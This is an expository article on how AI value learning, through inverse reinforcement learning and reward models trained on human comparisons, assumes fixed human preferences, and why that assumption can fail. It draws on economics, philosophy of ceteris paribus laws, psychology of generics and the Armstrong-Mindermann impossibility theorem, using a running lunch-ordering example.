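# Stability of human preferences assumed when AI systems infer values from behaviour

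## How AI systems infer values from behaviour, and where they assume fixed preferences

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or ratings, so that an AI system can act on it. Engineers use it because hardly anyone can write down what they want completely enough for a machine to follow, but almost everyone leaves a record of choices. Route planners and chat assistants both depend on it. Most value learning methods make a simplifying fixed-preference assumption, which is that a single unchanging reward function explains all of a person's observed choices. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. Whether a system that learned from someone's past choices still serves their wishes today depends on whether this assumption is roughly true for that person.

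Suppose an assistant orders lunch for an office worker, Ana. For four weeks it only records what she orders, which is soup twelve times, a sandwich six times and curry twice. It then uses these orders to give each meal a score, with soup highest, and places the orders itself from the fifth week. The scores don't show when or why Ana chose each meal. The counts behind them would be the same if a colleague had paid on both curry days, or if Ana had started the month on sandwiches and switched to soup, either permanently or in response to the weather.

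### From behaviour back to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. This suits chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but it suits household work much less well. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare machine-learning methods with older ones from economics in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They repeat an example from Paul Christiano and colleagues: nobody knows what reward function would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

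Inverse reinforcement learning computes a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), gave the problem its standard form and the first algorithms for solving it. Reward functions were attractive partly because they often describe behaviour far more briefly than a list of what to do in every circumstance. They also carry over to new circumstances. If Ana's usual café closes, a reward function that scores food for warmth and price can rank the menu next door, which a list of her past orders can't do.

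Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives every dish zero makes any order optimal, so it fits everything Ana has ordered but can't predict what she will order next. They proposed choosing reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the recorded features always miss something the person cared about. Treating each demonstration as clearly the best option therefore leads to inferring too much from it. Researchers moved to models in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so.

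These methods now work at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Some researchers have hoped for much more. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a scheme in which an AI system learns an explicit utility function (here, a reward function over whole histories) that captures what humans care about, and then pursues it more capably than humans could. An assistant that copied Ana's orders could at best match her. If it knew what she wanted, it could do better than she does, but its greater capability would also make a mistake about what she wants more harmful.

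### The noisy-choice formula

No method can get from behaviour to rewards without an assumption about how the two are related, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. The usual assumption is the noisy-choice formula. In a situation $s$, the probability that a person takes action $a$ is proportional to the exponential of beta times its reward:

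$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, r(s,a'))}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The lunch example is simple enough to need only the immediate reward $r$. When an action affects later options, as on a car journey, the model replaces $r$ with a total that includes expected later rewards.

Beta measures how closely choices follow rewards. When beta is zero, the person picks at random. As beta grows, the person chooses the best option more often, and in the limit always chooses it. Suppose Ana can order only soup, with a reward of 1, or a sandwich, with a reward of 0. She orders soup about 52 per cent of the time at a beta of 0.1, 73 per cent at 1, and 95 per cent at 3.

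With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_A - r_B))}$$

The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, multiplied by beta. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every reward and halving beta. The analyst therefore chooses the scale and zero point by convention, for instance by setting beta to 1 and the reward for curry to 0. Ana's twenty orders then give a reward of about 1.1 for a sandwich and 1.8 for soup, because the exponentials of 0, 1.1 and 1.8 are in the ratio of about 1 to 3 to 6, which matches her orders of curry, sandwiches and soup.

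The meaning of the noise is less settled than the formula. In the economists' version, Ana ordered one of her curries for a reason missing from the record, perhaps a cold, and it was the best choice given everything she knew. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats the same order as an optimisation error, in which Ana wanted soup more but failed to choose it. This second kind of choice is a lapse, which departs from the person's usual preference by chance or error and is not a sign of anything lasting.

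The economists' version includes something like a change of taste. It adds to each action's reward a random "preference shock" that the person feels but the observer cannot see. The standard model draws each shock independently, so wanting curry today doesn't make Ana more likely to want it tomorrow. A lasting change in taste would appear as a long run of shocks in the same direction, which the independence assumption rules out. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that computational convenience drives it.

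### Training on human comparisons

To train a chat assistant, developers show an annotator, a person paid to compare or rate AI outputs, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, adjusting it until the Bradley-Terry formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers have added other sources of feedback and sometimes skip the separate reward model, but the Bradley-Terry formula remains the textbook link between a judgment and a score.

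The person who chooses and the person the system serves are now different people. Ana's lunch record at least shows her own choices, whereas an annotator who preferred the shorter of two answers last spring stands in for millions of users who will read other answers later.

In another variant, the system is uncertain about what people want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot play a game in which both receive reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. The robot therefore has a reason to watch and learn before it acts. Although the robot is uncertain which function the human has, that function does not change during the game.

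### Three kinds of pooling

The fixed-preference assumption is easiest to see in the quantity that the fitting procedure maximises. Let $\theta$ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the reward function, such as the scores for Ana's dishes. Let $i$ count people and $t$ count occasions. A standard procedure, which Rawat and Rust set out for both economics and machine learning, looks for the $\theta$ that makes this product as large as possible:

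$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

The actions and situations carry the labels $i$ and $t$. The reward parameters carry neither.

Because $t$ is missing, the procedure pools Ana's orders over time. An order from January counts exactly as much as one from last week as evidence about the same numbers. If she ate sandwiches through June and soup from July, the procedure infers that she likes the two about equally, which was not true on any day of the year. There are mathematical results on how far such errors can spread.

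The model pools over people because $\theta$ has no index $i$. Fitting the product to a whole office gives everybody a single set of scores, closest to the tastes of whoever orders most often. Engineers can reduce this pooling without changing how the model treats time by giving each person or group a separate $\theta$. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study of serial fiction by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang that allows readers to differ in ways the data do not directly show. By contrast, a reward model trained in one week on the judgments of a thousand annotators pools heavily over people and hardly at all over time.

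Situations are harder because the formula only partly accounts for them. The reward can depend on $s$, but $s$ includes only what somebody chose to record. If the lunch software stores the menu and prices but not the weather, it merges cold days with warm ones, and Ana's steady liking for soup in the cold looks like a mild, erratic liking for soup in general. Her preferences haven't changed, and recording the weather would correct the mistake. It wouldn't help if she had stopped liking sandwiches.

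Pooling behaviour over time has troubled people who work on ambitious value learning. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader pointed out that someone with different life experiences would end up a different person with different values, so there seems to be no complete and consistent utility function to learn. The author conceded that anyone who believes this has good reason to think that every framework in which an AI system maximises a learned utility function will fail. The author suggested starting from the person as they are now, experiences included. This makes the definition of what the person wants depend on the date chosen, and it leaves open what happens when the system's own actions later change the person.

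### Why anyone assumes it

Economists assumed stable preferences long before machine learning researchers did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, the first is "revealed preferred" to the second. The theory's basic test of consistency is that she should never buy the second bundle when she can afford the first. Someone who orders soup on Monday and a sandwich on Tuesday, from the same menu at the same prices, fails this test. But the two orders are inconsistent only if her tastes stayed the same overnight. Without that assumption, each purchase reveals only her preference at the time, and the theory has little basis for comparing purchases made at different times.

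Assuming fixed preferences also reduces the amount of data needed. With ten dishes on the menu, a fixed reward function for Ana has nine numbers to estimate, because only the differences in reward between dishes matter. A year of workday lunches provides about 260 orders, which is ample. If the function can change freely every week, there are 468 numbers to estimate from the same 260 orders. Any method therefore has to assume some continuity, and assuming complete continuity leaves the fewest numbers to estimate.

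Assuming fixed preferences also yields testable predictions. If Ana's scores are constant, the ratio of her soup orders to her sandwich orders should be the same in March and in September, and it should not change when curry is taken off the menu. Some models of this type have predicted real behaviour well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh and predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths in data they had held back. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and correctly predicted how behaviour changed in the treated group. These tests mainly check whether preferences carry over to new trips and new policies. Held-back data from the same period as the rest cannot reveal a taste that drifts over years.

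The Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended fixed tastes in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains because "both are there, will be there next year, too". They hypothesised that tastes are stable over time and much the same from person to person, which would justify two of the three poolings. They argued that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, defined broadly enough to include time, knowledge and skill.

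This is possible because the theory distinguishes what people buy from what they ultimately want. Households want things like good health, music appreciation or social distinction, and they produce them from market goods, their own time and their skills. When someone listens to more and more good music, their taste has stayed the same, but practice has made each hour of listening yield more appreciation. The same amount of appreciation now takes less time and fewer goods to produce, so they consume more of it.

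Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the reverse case. The user wants euphoria, and past use means that each unit of it takes more heroin to produce. Suppose ten doses once produced ten units of euphoria, but each unit now takes two doses. A user who cuts back only to eight units will take sixteen doses. Heroin use has risen and the amount of euphoria has fallen, but the desire for euphoria has not changed. The account also has testable consequences, for example that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use of it only slightly.

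Their treatment of habit fits Ana more closely. Looking for a better deal takes effort, so a sensible buyer searches now and then and repeats the last choice in between. Let $C$ be the cost of a search, $p$ the price of the good and $\delta$ the rate at which the last search goes out of date with each purchase. The number of purchases between searches that minimises total cost is then approximately

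$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

If studying the menus costs Ana the equivalent of 2 euros, lunch costs 10 euros and her information decays by 1 per cent per lunch, she should study the menus about every six lunches. If her information decays four times as fast, she should study them twice as often. An observer who sees a run of identical orders and then a sudden switch might well report a change of taste, although on this account Ana wanted a good cheap lunch all along.

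### The reply to Stigler and Becker

The standard reply is that a theory is very hard to refute if it can redescribe every change of taste as a change in something else. If the price of soup has not changed, a defender can say that the price of warmth has. If that has not changed either, the defender can appeal to Ana's skill at enjoying soup, which nobody can measure. Stigler and Becker anticipated this objection and insisted that they were not just changing the language, because their accounts of advertising, addiction and fashion yield predictions that appeals to changing tastes do not. They also granted that their thesis cannot be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness to economic analysis.

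The philosopher Richard Bradley (2009) examined the limits of this strategy in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. In the simplest of his three models, every change of preference comes from new information, while the person's fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. The model works well for someone who learns that a sandwich contains an ingredient they avoid, but badly when the supposed new information has to be invented to save the theory, since an invented belief is just as ad hoc as an invented change of taste. Heroin poses a further difficulty because it acts on the brain, and if preferences are brain states, one would expect the drug to alter some of them directly.

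Empirical tests give some support to the worry. Becker's ideas on addiction grew into a model of "rational addiction", in which people take into account how today's consumption will affect their later wants, and economists reported confirming it for one good after another. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the usual test to aggregate data on milk, eggs and oranges, and found that these appeared addictive too. The test was picking up the fact that consumption in one period resembles consumption in the next. Many of the earlier confirmations were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed, although the theory can be tested, since a simpler version of the test has distinguished addiction from mere persistence.

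Stigler and Becker's argument is awkward for value learning because they defend fixed tastes at a different level from the one most software assumes. They hold constant the desire for euphoria, distinction or a good cheap lunch, and they expect demand for particular goods to shift whenever prices, knowledge or skills do. A lunch assistant that attaches fixed scores to soup and sandwiches holds constant what they expect to change. To use their argument, its designers would have to score the underlying goods and record everything that affects how hard they are to obtain, including what Ana knows about the menus and when she last checked them.

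## What a claim about most people most of the time can support

Stigler and Becker held tastes constant at the level of wants such as distinction, which they expected nearly everyone to share. Much of what psychologists know about wants at that level takes the weaker form of tendency claims, which are claims about motivation that hold for most people most of the time but not for all people always. "People want approval" is one example, since some people care little for approval and almost everyone acts against that want now and then. A single percentage for such a claim merges the share of people it holds for with the share of occasions on which it holds.

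### Four offices with the same average

Imagine four offices of 100 people each. Everyone orders either soup or a sandwich for lunch on 100 consecutive working days. In each office, 8,000 of the 10,000 orders are for soup. The offices differ only in how the 2,000 sandwich orders come about.

| Office | Who orders what | Chance that someone who has just ordered a sandwich orders soup next | Kind of exception |
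|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 80 people always order soup and 20 never do | 0 | Exceptional person |
| Erratic | Everyone orders soup with probability 0.8 each day | 0.8 | Lapse |
| Friday | Everyone orders soup from Monday to Thursday and a sandwich on Friday | 1 if the next order is for Monday to Thursday, 0 if it is for a Friday | Exceptional situation |
| Switched | Everyone ordered soup for 80 days and has ordered sandwiches for the last 20 | 0 | Lasting change |

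In the divided office, the sandwich is ordered by an exceptional person, whose lasting preferences differ from most people's. In the erratic office, the sandwich is a lapse, like ticking the wrong box on the order form, and the person still prefers soup. If people there enjoy an occasional change, however, the sandwiches are not lapses, and a good assistant would copy the mixture. The Friday office has an exceptional situation, a recognisable circumstance in which a person's usual preference does not apply. The switched office has been through a lasting change, after which people's earlier choices no longer show what they want.

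An engineer who pools all the orders and fits the noisy-choice formula gets the same answer for every office. With beta set to 1, soup is worth about 1.39 more than a sandwich, because that difference produces soup orders 80 per cent of the time. Suppose an assistant concludes that everyone prefers soup and serves only soup for the next 100 days. In the erratic office it makes no mistakes, if the sandwiches really were lapses. In the divided office it serves 2,000 unwanted lunches, all to the same 20 people. In the Friday office it also serves 2,000, one a week to each person. In the switched office all 10,000 lunches are wrong. Always serving soup would have matched 80 per cent of past orders in all four offices.

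An observer can't tell from one sandwich which office it came from, since sandwiches make up a fifth of the orders in each. After a sandwich, the chance of soup on the next working day is 0 in the divided and switched offices, 0.8 in the erratic office and 1 in the Friday office. If the observer doesn't know the date of the order and thinks the four offices equally likely, the chance of soup is the average of these, 0.45, which is far below the 0.8 that the overall average suggests. A second sandwich the next day would rule out the Friday office. It would also make the erratic office less likely, because a person there orders sandwiches on both days in only one pair of days in 25, against about one in five in the divided and switched offices. To tell those two apart, the observer needs the person's earlier orders.

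### What philosophers make of exceptions

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), argued that laws of causation have no exceptions. If someone pulls upwards with a force of one ton on a body weighing three tons, the body stays where it is. But it now presses down with only two tons, so the pull has had its full effect even though gravity outweighs it. Mill concluded that a law should describe how a body tends to move, since other forces may stop it from moving that way. What people call an exception is a second law at work, and that law probably operates in ordinary cases too, just as the air that holds up a balloon also slows falling stones.

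Suppose an employee reports a popular manager's fraud and loses every friend in the office. On Mill's view, she may want approval as much as anyone, but her sense of duty outweighed that desire. The same sense of duty probably affects the colleagues who kept quiet, perhaps by making them uneasy. An observer who treats her report as noise would discard evidence about her colleagues as well as her.

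A tendency in Mill's sense is a pull that operates in every case, whatever the outcome, whereas a tendency claim is about how often an outcome occurs. Mill called generalisations drawn from common observation "rough" and granted that they usually have exceptions. Working out the outcome from the pulls requires a rule for combining them, such as the addition of forces in mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) reports John Earman and John Roberts's objection that citing a tendency does not by itself explain what happened, because the tendency may not have been dominant. There is no established rule for adding a wish for approval to a sense of duty, but many inverse reinforcement learning models assume one by computing reward as a weighted sum of features.

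Other philosophers accept the exceptions and add the condition *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". The phrase has two uses. In the comparative use, "other things being equal, people prefer the option that brings more approval" compares two cases that differ only in approval. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning people to more or less approval, even if they don't know what else affects the choice. They learn an average for the population they sampled, which can rise even if some people in the sample move the other way.

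The second use excludes interference, as in "people seek approval unless something interferes". The claim is false without this condition, because there are counterexamples, but if the condition is open-ended, the claim may mean only that people seek approval except when they don't. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, replies that a hedged claim can have a definite meaning even if the person making it cannot list the exceptions. On this account, the claim is about a causal mechanism, and the nature of that mechanism determines what counts as interference, even if nobody knows it yet. This reply works for approval-seeking only if a reasonably unified mechanism produces it.

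Gerhard Schurz reads such claims as statements about what is normal. "Birds can fly" means that birds normally can, which implies that most birds can, and this can be checked by counting. Schurz argues that normal cases should be common because living things regulate themselves, and lineages that were usually outside their normal state would have died out. The argument is more convincing for flight than for lunch preferences, and critics dispute the step from "normally" to "most" even in biology. In any case, most orders are for soup in all four offices, so that fact alone doesn't show which kind of exception is present.

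How much an exception to a claim matters also depends on who uses the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes James Woodward's observation that drugs or brain surgery could make a selfish person unselfish, and that economists ignore this partly because it is rare. Someone predicting market prices can ignore it too, but an assistant serving a person who has changed in this way can't.

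*Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016), a philosophy paper, draws a distinction close to the one between a lapse and an exceptional situation. It separates generalisations that fail when some outside condition is wrong from those that fail because of an unlucky arrangement of microscopic details. An investigator can hope to find the outside condition and add it to the rule, as someone might add "except on Fridays", but a failure due to microscopic details gives no exception that could be stated in the rule's own terms.

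### Explaining a choice without predicting it

In *A plea for mechanisms* (1998), Jon Elster argues that social science should aim for something weaker than laws. He proposes mechanisms, which are common, recognisable causal patterns that "allow us to explain but not to predict", because we generally don't know what triggers them or what their net effect will be. Elster borrows an example from George Vaillant, who suggested that for every child who becomes an alcoholic in response to an alcoholic home, another may avoid alcohol in response to the same home. Either outcome can be explained once the child has grown up, but nobody could have predicted which it would be.

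If half the children react each way, their average drinking might look much like everyone else's, and a researcher could report that the home had no effect although it had strongly affected every child. Value learning has a similar problem. Of two teenagers who badly want a teacher's approval, one may work hard for it and the other may make a show of despising it. A system that treats behaviour as a direct sign of reward would conclude that only the first wants approval.

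In another of Elster's examples, training makes swimmers both more skilful and more confident. Skill lowers the risk of drowning but confidence can raise it, so a swimmer whose confidence grows faster than their skill may be in more danger than a beginner. In *The Best Swimmers Drown*, the philosopher Johannes Persson objects that adding causal detail should not threaten an explanation, but seems to threaten Elster's. Losing an explanation this way would help value learning. If researchers found out what makes one teenager conform and another rebel, they could replace the mechanism with an exceptional situation or an exceptional kind of person, and a system could use either to predict behaviour.

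Mill was more hopeful about prediction, at least for crowds. He compared the study of human nature to the study of tides. Lander University's *Chapter 10. "A Science of Human Nature" by John Stuart Mill* explains that the study of tides is inexact because nobody can measure all the local conditions. Mill also held that what is only probable of a person picked at random can be practically certain of a large group. In the erratic office, the expected number of soups is 80 a day with a standard deviation of 4, so a caterer who cooks 90 portions will nearly always have enough. In the divided office, the number is exactly 80 every day. But a caterer who cooks 80 portions will be wrong every day in the Friday office, where the right number is 100 or 0, and will throw away all 80 in the switched office. Group predictions are much more reliable when people differ from each other than when something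 changes everyone's choice at once.

### From groups to individuals

The psychologist Peter Molenaar stated the general condition in a 2004 manifesto for studying people one at a time. A process is *ergodic* if statistics taken across many people at one moment match statistics taken across many moments for one person. This requires every person to follow the same statistical process, and that process to stay the same over time. Only the erratic office meets both requirements. About 80 per cent of its people order soup on any given day, and each of them orders soup on about 80 per cent of days. In the divided office, 80 per cent of people order soup each day, but nobody orders it on anywhere near 80 per cent of days. In the switched office, each person orders soup on 80 per cent of days, but the share of people ordering it is not 80 per cent on any day.

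A relation between two variables across people can even reverse within one person. Ellen Hamaker gives the example of typing. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more. A manager who relied on the pattern across typists would wrongly advise a typist to speed up to make fewer mistakes.

Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus measured the size of the problem in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018). They used six sets of repeated measurements, each with 87 to 94 participants and an equal number of measurements per participant, so they could calculate the same statistic across people and within each person from equal amounts of data. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals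 than within groups. Applying a group result to a single person would therefore produce more frequent and larger errors than the group's margin of error suggests.

Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied in 2019 that ergodicity is sufficient for applying group results to individuals but not necessary. People may differ in their usual level of anxiety, for instance, while a bad night's sleep raises everyone's anxiety by the same amount. That process is not ergodic, but a model that separates usual levels from daily changes can still use group data to estimate the effect of sleep on one person. This is a good objection to treating every group result as useless for individuals, but it does not help someone who has only a survey from a single day, which can't separate levels from changes. The 2018 data also came largely from studies of emotions and symptoms, and the ratio may be different for choices.

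A claim about a general tendency is easier to apply if we know in advance which people it fits. Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen thought people might be able to tell us this themselves. In *On Predicting Some of the People Some of the Time* (1974), they asked 64 students how much their friendliness varied across situations and split them at the median. They then compared six measures of friendliness, including reports from parents and a peer and the student's behaviour in a group discussion. The measures correlated at 0.57 on average among students who reported less variation and at 0.27 among the rest. For conscientiousness, Bem and Allen instead sorted students by how uneven their questionnaire answers were. The average correlation was 0.45 among students with more even answers and 0.09 among the rest.

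If these results held up, an assistant could ask its users how far their behaviour depends on the situation. But each half contained only about 32 students, and with groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap between two single correlations as large as the one between 0.57 and 0.27 about one time in six. Averaging over the fifteen pairs of measures makes the result firmer, but less than fifteen independent pairs would, since the same students supply all of them. William Chaplin and Lewis Goldberg repeated the study with more traits in 1984 and failed to reproduce the difference. It is plausible that some people are more predictable than others, but asking them is an unreliable way to identify them. The general tendency remains a reasonable first guess about a stranger, provided that the system replaces it with evidence from that person's own choices as they come in.

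### How people read "people want approval"

"People want approval" is a *generic*, a sentence that generalises about a category without a quantity word such as "most" or "some". Whether a generic sounds true does not depend on numbers alone. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that "ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although there are more female ducks than egg-laying ones. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" also sounds true, although fewer than 1 per cent of them do. Danger seems to make people readier to accept a generic, but Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Counterexamples rarely refute a generic, so it is easy to keep believing one about people without asking how many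 people it doesn't fit.

Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman (2010) compared when people accept a generic with what they infer from it. They told some participants that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of lorches, an invented animal, had purple feathers, and asked whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. Others read only the sentence and estimated the percentage. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues report in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* that people accepted the generic at an average of about 69 per cent but inferred an average of about 96 per cent from it. For sentences with "most", the two averages were nearly equal, at about 77 and 78 per cent.

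The figure of 69 is the average of all the percentages at which a participant answered "true", not the minimum that participants required. Someone who accepts the sentence whenever at least half of lorches have purple feathers says "true" at 50, 70 and 90, and so scores 70. The result therefore fits a threshold of about half, which is modest but not negligible evidence. The larger distortion occurs when readers take a sentence that could rest on half the animals as a claim about nearly all of them.

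The same thing happens with groups of people. Cella and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 665 participants in total. In one, 213 adults read about either animals or groups of people on an invented island, and the gap between accepting and inferring did not differ reliably between the two. In a separate check without generics, participants expected members of a human group to vary more than animals of one kind. Generic wording seems to have overridden that expectation. Someone who knows that people differ may still take "people want approval" to cover nearly everyone.

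Neufeld and colleagues doubt that generics are special in this respect. They object that the original study compared generics with too few alternatives, and they cite newer experiments that two of them ran with Kevin Reuter. The experimenters included words such as "usually" and "typically" and corrected what they saw as flaws in the original method. They found a gap for sentences with quantity words too, including "most". If that is right, writing "most people want approval" only partly solves the problem. A writer who means 80 per cent of a particular sample would do better to give the number and describe the sample.

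### Whether language models overgeneralise in the same way

Many people now read research through chatbot summaries, which can broaden a claim before anyone reads it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it used a generic statement, described results in the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the prompt only asked for a summary, 19 of Claude 2's summaries contained one, compared with 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. The most common change was from a statement with a quantity to a generic one.

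Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds by about three quarters. Peters and Chin-Yee also had several models summarise 100 full medical articles for which experts had already written summaries. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

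These figures measure how far a summary departs from its source, and a departure is not always an error. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening, though many careful writers would make that change. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. The models also date from early 2025 or before, several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026.

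A newer study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), looked at how models interpret generics as well as how they write them. It presented 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". People and models rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. For generics, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points below laypeople's and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 below, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 above and DeepSeek's 0.53 above. If the specialists' ratings are the right standard, laypeople interpreted generics too broadly and the models interpreted them more broadly still. The past tense also lowered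 the models' ratings less than laypeople's.

Peters and colleagues then asked how best to report a significant result of medium size from one study. Only 6 per cent of the human participants chose the bare generic, and many criticised it as overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose it 52 per cent of the time, often on the ground that it was clear and direct. DeepSeek, like the humans, mostly chose "this study suggests". A developer who asks a model that favours generics, as ChatGPT-5 did, to summarise what people want may well read "people want approval" where the original study reported a percentage of one sample.

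## Mathematical results on wrongly assuming fixed preferences

An engineer who fits one fixed reward function to a person's choices overlooks exceptions, much like someone who reads the claim "people want approval". A short calculation shows the effect.

Ana's canteen offers soup (A) and a sandwich (B). In 80 per cent of situations she prefers soup by 2 units of reward, and in the other 20 per cent she prefers the sandwich by 2 units. The software doesn't record which kind of situation she is in. Her choices follow the noisy-choice formula with a beta of 1, so she orders what she prefers about 88 per cent of the time. Her overall chance of ordering soup is therefore

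$$P(A) = 0.8 \times 0.881 + 0.2 \times 0.119 \approx 0.73$$

A Bradley-Terry model with a single fixed reward difference gives the same probability of 0.73 when that difference is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 0.99. Ana's preference is always 2 units strong, but she sometimes prefers the other lunch, so the model makes her preference look weaker than it is.

Ana's average preference for soup is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$, which is higher than the fitted difference of 0.99. If the sandwich came with a discount worth 1.1 units to her, an assistant relying on the fit would order it every day, although always ordering soup would suit her better. More data would only make the assistant more confident in 0.99. Even if Ana preferred each lunch by 20 units in its own situations, the fitted difference would rise only to 1.39, the same as for the four offices. If the situations split 50/50, the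 fitted difference would be 0, and she would appear indifferent however strong her preferences were each day.

The same 73 per cent could come from someone who always prefers soup by 0.99 units, or from someone who always prefers it by 2 units but chooses more erratically, with a beta of about 0.49. Recording the situation would distinguish Ana from both, because she orders soup 88 per cent of the time in one kind of situation and 12 per cent in the other. But it would not show whether she wants the sandwich in the second kind or keeps ordering it by mistake.

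### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can settle this question. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including every bias and error. Together these produce a policy $\pi$, the person's complete pattern of behaviour. Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two:

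$$\text{for all } \pi \text{ and } R, \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that } p(R) = \pi$$

The proof takes one line. Choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

For example, suppose Ana orders soup on ordinary days and cake when she is tired. All of these explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Soup on ordinary days, cake when tired | She takes what she wants most |
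| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |
| Cake on ordinary days, soup when tired | She takes what she wants least |
| Soup every day | She takes what she wants most, but gives in to cake when tired |

When Ana is tired, an assistant will bring her cake if it accepts the first explanation and soup if it accepts the last. The theorem assumes the observer already knows exactly what Ana does in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. This problem is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, because an observer who knows that a person chooses perfectly can remove much of that ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments.

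The theorem also covers behaviour that changes, because a "situation" can include everything that has happened so far. If Ana switches from sandwiches to soup in July, her wants may have changed, or she may have wanted soup all along and ordered badly until then. Behaviour alone therefore cannot confirm or refute the fixed-preference assumption.

Choosing the simplest explanation cannot separate what someone wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits Ana's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into the first, second or third explanation, so all three are close to that minimum. Reversing any explanation, so that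 the person wants the opposite and chooses as badly as possible, adds only two minus signs to the program.

They also argue that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, since it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. This is a conjecture supported by examples, and the results on simplicity hold only for programming languages in which the basic operations are short. The theorem itself depends on neither the conjecture nor the simplicity results. Whatever an AI system does, its worst-case loss across the reward functions that fit the behaviour is at least half the largest loss possible.

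The usual reply is that modest assumptions about people may be enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will let a system learn the rest from data.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested reward inference on randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Inference was very poor when it treated a biased chooser, such as a short-sighted one, as merely making random errors. It often did much better when it allowed for the right type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength.

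So the reply works for biases that researchers can describe in advance, but less well for Ana's cake, because "she gives in when tired" and "she wants cake when tired" predict the same orders. To decide between them, the assistant would have to assume what it is trying to learn. Asking Ana would help only if her answer reflects what she wants better than her order does.

### How far small errors in the model spread

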